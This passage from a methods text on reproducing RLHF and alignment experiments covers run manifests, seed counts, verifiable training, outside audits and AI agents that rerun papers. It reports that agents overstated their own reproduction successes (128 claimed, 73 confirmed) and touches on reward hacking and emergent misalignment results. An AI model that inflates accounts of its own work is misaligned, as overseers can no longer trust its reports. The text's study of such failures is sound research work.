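Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a form of RLHF that keeps updating the reward model, and tested a correction meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. They answered "yes" to all five reproducibility questions. The paper gives the learning rates, sampling temperature, seed, number formats, laptop GPU and the judge's full prompt. Neither the experiments section nor the appendix of experimental details gives any library versions, though the public code may. None of the five questions asks for version numbers, so the authors could honestly answer "yes" to all of them without reporting any.

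The checklist's answer about statistics mentions a two-sided binomial test, but the paper's tables report one-sided tests. The difference matters for the version of the correction that needs no access to the true preferences. Its answers beat those of ordinary RLHF in 242 comparisons and lost in 201, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.029. The two-sided p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

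Either test also accounts only for chance in the choice of test questions. The team trained all the language models with one seed, 42, so the p-values don't show whether another seed would give a different winner.

### The run manifest

A run manifest is a machine-readable record of everything that determined a run. Verma offers a template and ties its fields to failures they would help prevent. The table is a longer version for an invented GRPO run with a reward model. It includes several file hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. The last column names an earlier case where the field would have helped.

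| Field | Example entry | Relevant case |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit a41f9c2, no local changes | The verl bug that Qi's team fixed before its GRPO runs |
| Lock file | Hash 7be0…; TRL 0.26.2, transformers 4.57.3, PyTorch 2.9.0, vLLM 0.12.0, DeepSpeed 0.18.2 | TRL's changed KL default |
| Container | Digest sha256:c93d… | OpenAI's 2019 code, which needs TensorFlow 1.x |
| Hardware | 8 H100s with 80 GB, driver 570.86.15, CUDA 12.8 | Test answers that changed with the GPU type |
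| Precision and kernels | BF16 with an FP32 copy of the weights, TF32 off, FlashAttention 2 | BF16 runs that collapsed when FP16 runs did not |
| Optimizer | PyTorch's Adam, ε = 10^−5, learning rate 10^−6 | The two versions of Adam |
| Distributed training | ZeRO stage 2, optimizer offloaded, 4 micro-batches per update | DeepSpeed's lost gradients |
| Rollout engine | Full launch command, BF16, temperature 1.0, no repetition penalty | The launch flags that Verma could not recover |
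| Loss | β = 0.04, "dapo" averaging, old probabilities recomputed, TIS cap of 2 | GRPO runs with different objectives |
| Chat template | Hash, plus three full prompts as token IDs | Ollama's extra start token |
| Truncation | Limit of 1,024 prompt tokens, 0.4% of prompts cut; reward model receives the same prompt | The stories missing from Wen's experiment |
| Data | Hash and archive address of every file | The files missing from OpenAI's server |
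| Seeds | 0, 1 and 2, all reported | The one LoRA seed in five without emergent misalignment |
| Evaluation | Evaluator's commit, engine, judge's exact name and date, scoring code | AISI's averages, which divide four rates by six |

A lock file lists the exact version of every installed package, including those the researcher didn't choose but another library needs. A container is a packaged copy of the code with its libraries and system files. Authors should cite the container's digest, a hash of its contents, because a tag such as "latest" can refer to a different container a month later.

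A knowledgeable reader can find a fault in the invented run from its manifest. The run used DeepSpeed 0.18.2 with an offloaded optimizer and four micro-batches, which is one of the combinations that lost gradients. The researchers could not have known this in December 2025, but a reader today can work out that the model learned from only a quarter of each batch.

The training program should write the manifest itself, after loading everything, because what runs can differ from what the researcher planned. Verma planned one experiment in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for newer GPUs. On an H100, vLLM converts NVFP4 weights to BF16, so the experiment used another 4-bit format, NF4, but kept the NVFP4 label. Verma's template also gives verl's version as "0.5.x", omitting the last digit, which Verma tells readers elsewhere in the book to record.

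A hash can show whether two copies of a file are identical, but it cannot restore a lost file, so the data field also needs an address in a lasting archive. Nobody outside the company can archive a hosted judge, but authors can save the answers it scored and the verdicts it returned. Apart from storing the data and the container, all this probably takes a few hours of programming for the first run and almost none after that.

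### Tests that a record cannot replace

Even if the teams behind the mixed-policy methods had published perfect manifests in 2025, readers would have seen DeepSpeed's version number with no sign that anything was wrong. Finding the bug required a comparison with other software. A team that reports a new method should therefore also run its baseline in a second framework, where the same silent bug is less likely to occur. If full runs are too expensive, comparing the loss and gradients from the two frameworks over the first few updates catches many errors.

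For online reinforcement learning, the team should also log the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Verma's check for a faster rollout engine is a useful template because it specifies the details. The faster and ordinary engines process the same text for 100 to 500 prompts, and the KL divergence covers only the tokens that the model generated. In one case, computing the divergence in 32 bits instead of 64 changed whether an engine passed.

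The log should include the largest gap as well as the average. If 999 tokens have a gap of 0.001 and one has a gap of 5, the average is only 0.006.

A third test is to rerun a fixed set of experiments after each upgrade. In *AgentJet*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for their reinforcement learning framework. For important versions, AI agents repeat the same training tasks, and the team plots the reward curves by commit. The curves overlap closely, so the team concludes that its changes have not made training worse.

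This routine would probably catch a bug that clearly lowers reward. It is less reliable for small effects, because the team doesn't report how much these curves vary between seeds. It could also miss a change in alignment, since reward can rise while accuracy stays flat, as in Wen's experiment. For alignment training, the fixed set should include tests of the finished model's behavior. The reruns should also use the new versions of outside libraries, since many of the changes described earlier came from those libraries.

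### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a team compares two versions of a training program and runs each one n times. Scores within a version have a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference between the versions is δ. The measured difference then has a standard error of

σ · √(2/n)

At the 5% significance level, the team accepts a difference as real if it is more than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference lay exactly at that limit, the measured one would fall short half the time. To detect the effect in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), δ has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above the limit:

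δ = (z₁ + z₂) · σ · √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per version, or per arm:

n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / δ²

The averaging bug in OpenRLHF is a good test case. Fixing it alone raised the score by 0.8 points, and the two sets of runs had a combined standard deviation of about 0.85:

n ≈ 15.7 × 0.85² / 0.8² ≈ 17.7

Reliably detecting an effect of this size would therefore take about 18 runs per arm. Limozin's group had three, which gave it at most about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect. For the optimizer bug's effect of 5.1 points, the formula gives less than one run, but a team still needs at least three per arm to estimate σ. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when σ is an estimate.

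Part of σ comes from training and part from testing. Testing each trained model m times reduces only the second part:

σ² = σ²(training) + σ²(testing) / m

The next table assumes standard deviations of 2 points for training and 6 for testing, and a true difference of 3 points.

| Tests per trained model | σ² | Training runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 14 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 8 |

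Testing usually takes much less compute than training, so running ten tests per model is worthwhile here. But even with unlimited testing, the team would still need seven training runs per arm.

Noise in testing alone can reverse a conclusion. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model trained in BF16 scored 6.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained in NF4 in a single test. Over four tests, the NF4 model averaged 52.5% and the BF16 model 50.0%, and the difference was not significant.

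Comparing misalignment rates also requires large samples. By a similar calculation, distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430 answers from each model. Those answers measure only the two trained models, so testing the training method still requires training runs with several seeds.

### Bugs, old hardware and expensive runs

A frozen container preserves the original software's bugs. That helps researchers reproduce the original result, but to test whether the claim is true, they should also run the experiment on current, corrected software. If the results differ by more than the variation between random seeds, the upgrade is a likely cause.

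Containers also become harder to run over time, because they do not include the GPU or its driver, which belong to the host machine. Differences between current machines can also cause failures. On the cluster that Salunkhe and colleagues used, one AI agent had eight build and dependency failures on papers with code, data and weights, five of them because packages had no version for the cluster's Arm processors. Authors can make a later port easier by publishing reference numbers alongside the container, such as token probabilities for a hundred fixed prompts and the loss for the first ten updates. Huang's team needed numbers like these to find the difference between the two versions of Adam, and could get them only because an old machine still ran OpenAI's program.

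Exact repetition shows only that the record is complete, not that the finding is robust, because a rerun with the same seed reproduces any effect of chance in the original. Drake and Eberstadt's fifth LoRA seed, for example, should show almost no misalignment however often someone reruns it. An exact rerun is still useful because, if a later replication fails, a mistake in the original numbers is a less likely explanation.

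Cost is the most serious of these objections. Chandna's team needed 576 GPU-hours for each run with full stories. Eighteen runs per arm would take 20,736 GPU-hours, or about $41,000 at the $2 per hour that Salunkhe's team assumes for an H100. Few academic groups can pay that for one comparison. But a group that can afford only three runs per arm can turn the formula around and report the smallest effect it could reliably detect:

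δ ≈ 2.8 · σ · √(2/3) ≈ 2.3σ

With σ = 0.85, this is about 2 points. Readers would then know that a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a difference of 1 point. Running more seeds on a smaller model can also help, although the noise may differ at a larger scale.

### Checking a closed laboratory's claim

A company that keeps its weights private can still let others check parts of a claim. Four ways of doing this can find different errors, and the table compares them on three errors that resemble earlier cases.

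| Approach | Text missing from prompts | Gradients lost in a library | A lucky seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published logs, prompts and answers | Found, if the prompts are complete | Perhaps, if the gradients look too small | Found only with logs from several seeds |
| Outside reviewers with access | Found, if they read the prompts | Found, if they use a second framework | Found, if they can run more seeds |
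| Verifiable training | Missed | Missed, because the check repeats the bug | Missed, because the check repeats the seed |
| AI agents that rerun the paper | Easily missed if the score matches | Found, if they use other software | Found, if they change the seed |

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a form of graded disclosure for authors who cannot share their code. With each paper, they would submit their training logs, the model's outputs and the code that computes the scores. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper, recompute the scores and publish the outcome alongside the paper. For an alignment claim, the outputs would be the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. Readers could then see if a judge had counted security flaws in code as misalignment, as happened in the attempt to repeat Betley's experiment with 4-bit adapters.

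The checks take little time. Five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short scoring script and 45 to 60 minutes to check a long one, though the study was small and did not measure how many errors they caught. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the output files and that logs do not fully prevent test data from leaking into training.

Outside reviewers with access to the model and the training software could do much more, including running the experiments missing from the comparison between Anthropic and AISI. The best available figure on how much the original authors' help matters comes from ordinary papers. Raff, cited by Hicsonmez and colleagues, tried to reimplement 255 papers without using their code. He succeeded with 63.5% overall and with 85% of those whose authors helped. Authors may be more willing to help when their papers are sound, so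 the gap probably overstates the effect of their help. It is also weak evidence about reviewers inside a company, who may need its permission to see certain files or publish their findings. To make such a review credible, the company and the reviewers could agree in advance on the claim, the tests and the right to publish a negative result.

### Verifiable training on different hardware

Verifiable training lets an auditor confirm that a stated program and dataset produced a given set of weights. The auditor repeats the training and compares the results, but rounding differences between GPU types would normally make the two sets of weights diverge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solves this by computing in a more precise format than the target format and rounding the intermediate results.

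Rounding removes most of the tiny differences between GPUs, but it can fail for numbers close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer and auditor round to two decimals, and one GPU computes 0.1249999 while the other computes 0.1250001, the first result becomes 0.12 and the second 0.13. The trainer therefore logs how it rounded numbers near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

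If the final weights differ, the two parties compare hashes of earlier checkpoints to find the first update on which they disagree. A binary search takes about 13 comparisons for a run of 7,800 updates.

The method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50, an image model, and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead describes software that fixes the order of additions on every type of hardware, with a referee to settle disputes between two parties who claim different results.

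Of the four approaches, this one gives the strongest evidence that the stated program produced these weights. But Srivastava's experiments used small models and no separate rollout engine, and the auditor has to pay for a second training run. The auditor also needs the code and the data, so a company would have to trust someone with both. Passing the check also doesn't show that the program is correct. A run that lost most of its gradients in DeepSpeed would pass as long as the auditor's copy lost them too.

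### AI agents that rerun papers

In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents can take over reproducing published results. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they specified one result to reproduce, how closely the agent had to match it, and a compute budget of at most 96 H100 GPU-hours. A language model then graded each run from its logs and outputs.

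| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, while the grader confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes and had 10, while another underreported, claiming 19 when it had 27. The grader also made errors, with an F1 score of 0.82 against human graders, where 1 would mean complete agreement on which runs had succeeded.

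A failed attempt is therefore only weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80% of published results are correct, and an agent reproduces half of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. After a failure, the probability that the result is correct is still

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

In the benchmark, 76 of the 400 runs used a faithful version of the method and still missed the target. The team could not tell whether the agent, the seed, the hardware or the paper was the cause.

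The main attraction is the low cost, about $12 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money and ran each agent once per paper, so the success rates probably understate what the best agents can do. Large experiments remain difficult. In the group of papers with the highest compute budget, only 1 of 48 runs succeeded, and the agents used 6% of the available GPU time. Chandna's runs would exceed even that budget.

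A much larger effort used agents to try to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, instructs them to identify a paper's main claims and log their work on each one. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judging confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every examined claim in 266 of them, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or in dispute. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a good reason not to rely on a single attempt.

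Training can make agents better at replicating research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs a larger coding model. Each task was to recreate one figure from a paper within an hour, using a seventh of a GPU. On papers from fields it had not trained on, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks. The scores only rank the attempts, so they don't establish whether a paper's claim was true. The judge that scored the attempts was built on GPT-5.5, the same model behind Faraday's coding tool, though human experts broadly agreed with it that Faraday did better.

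Agents can look for faults without repeating a whole experiment. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 problems that people reported in the public code of 1,149 papers, and tests whether agents can find them. *ReproBridge* (2026) packages repaired code with its environment, launch scripts and a guide that explains each repair, so the next person does not have to start again.

When an agent checks an alignment claim, what it is told to reproduce matters as much as its skill. Wen's published code reproduces the original training pattern, so an agent that only had to match the reward and accuracy curves could have reported success without noticing that most of the story was missing from the prompts. The agent would also need instructions to read a sample of the prompts and judge whether a person could answer them.
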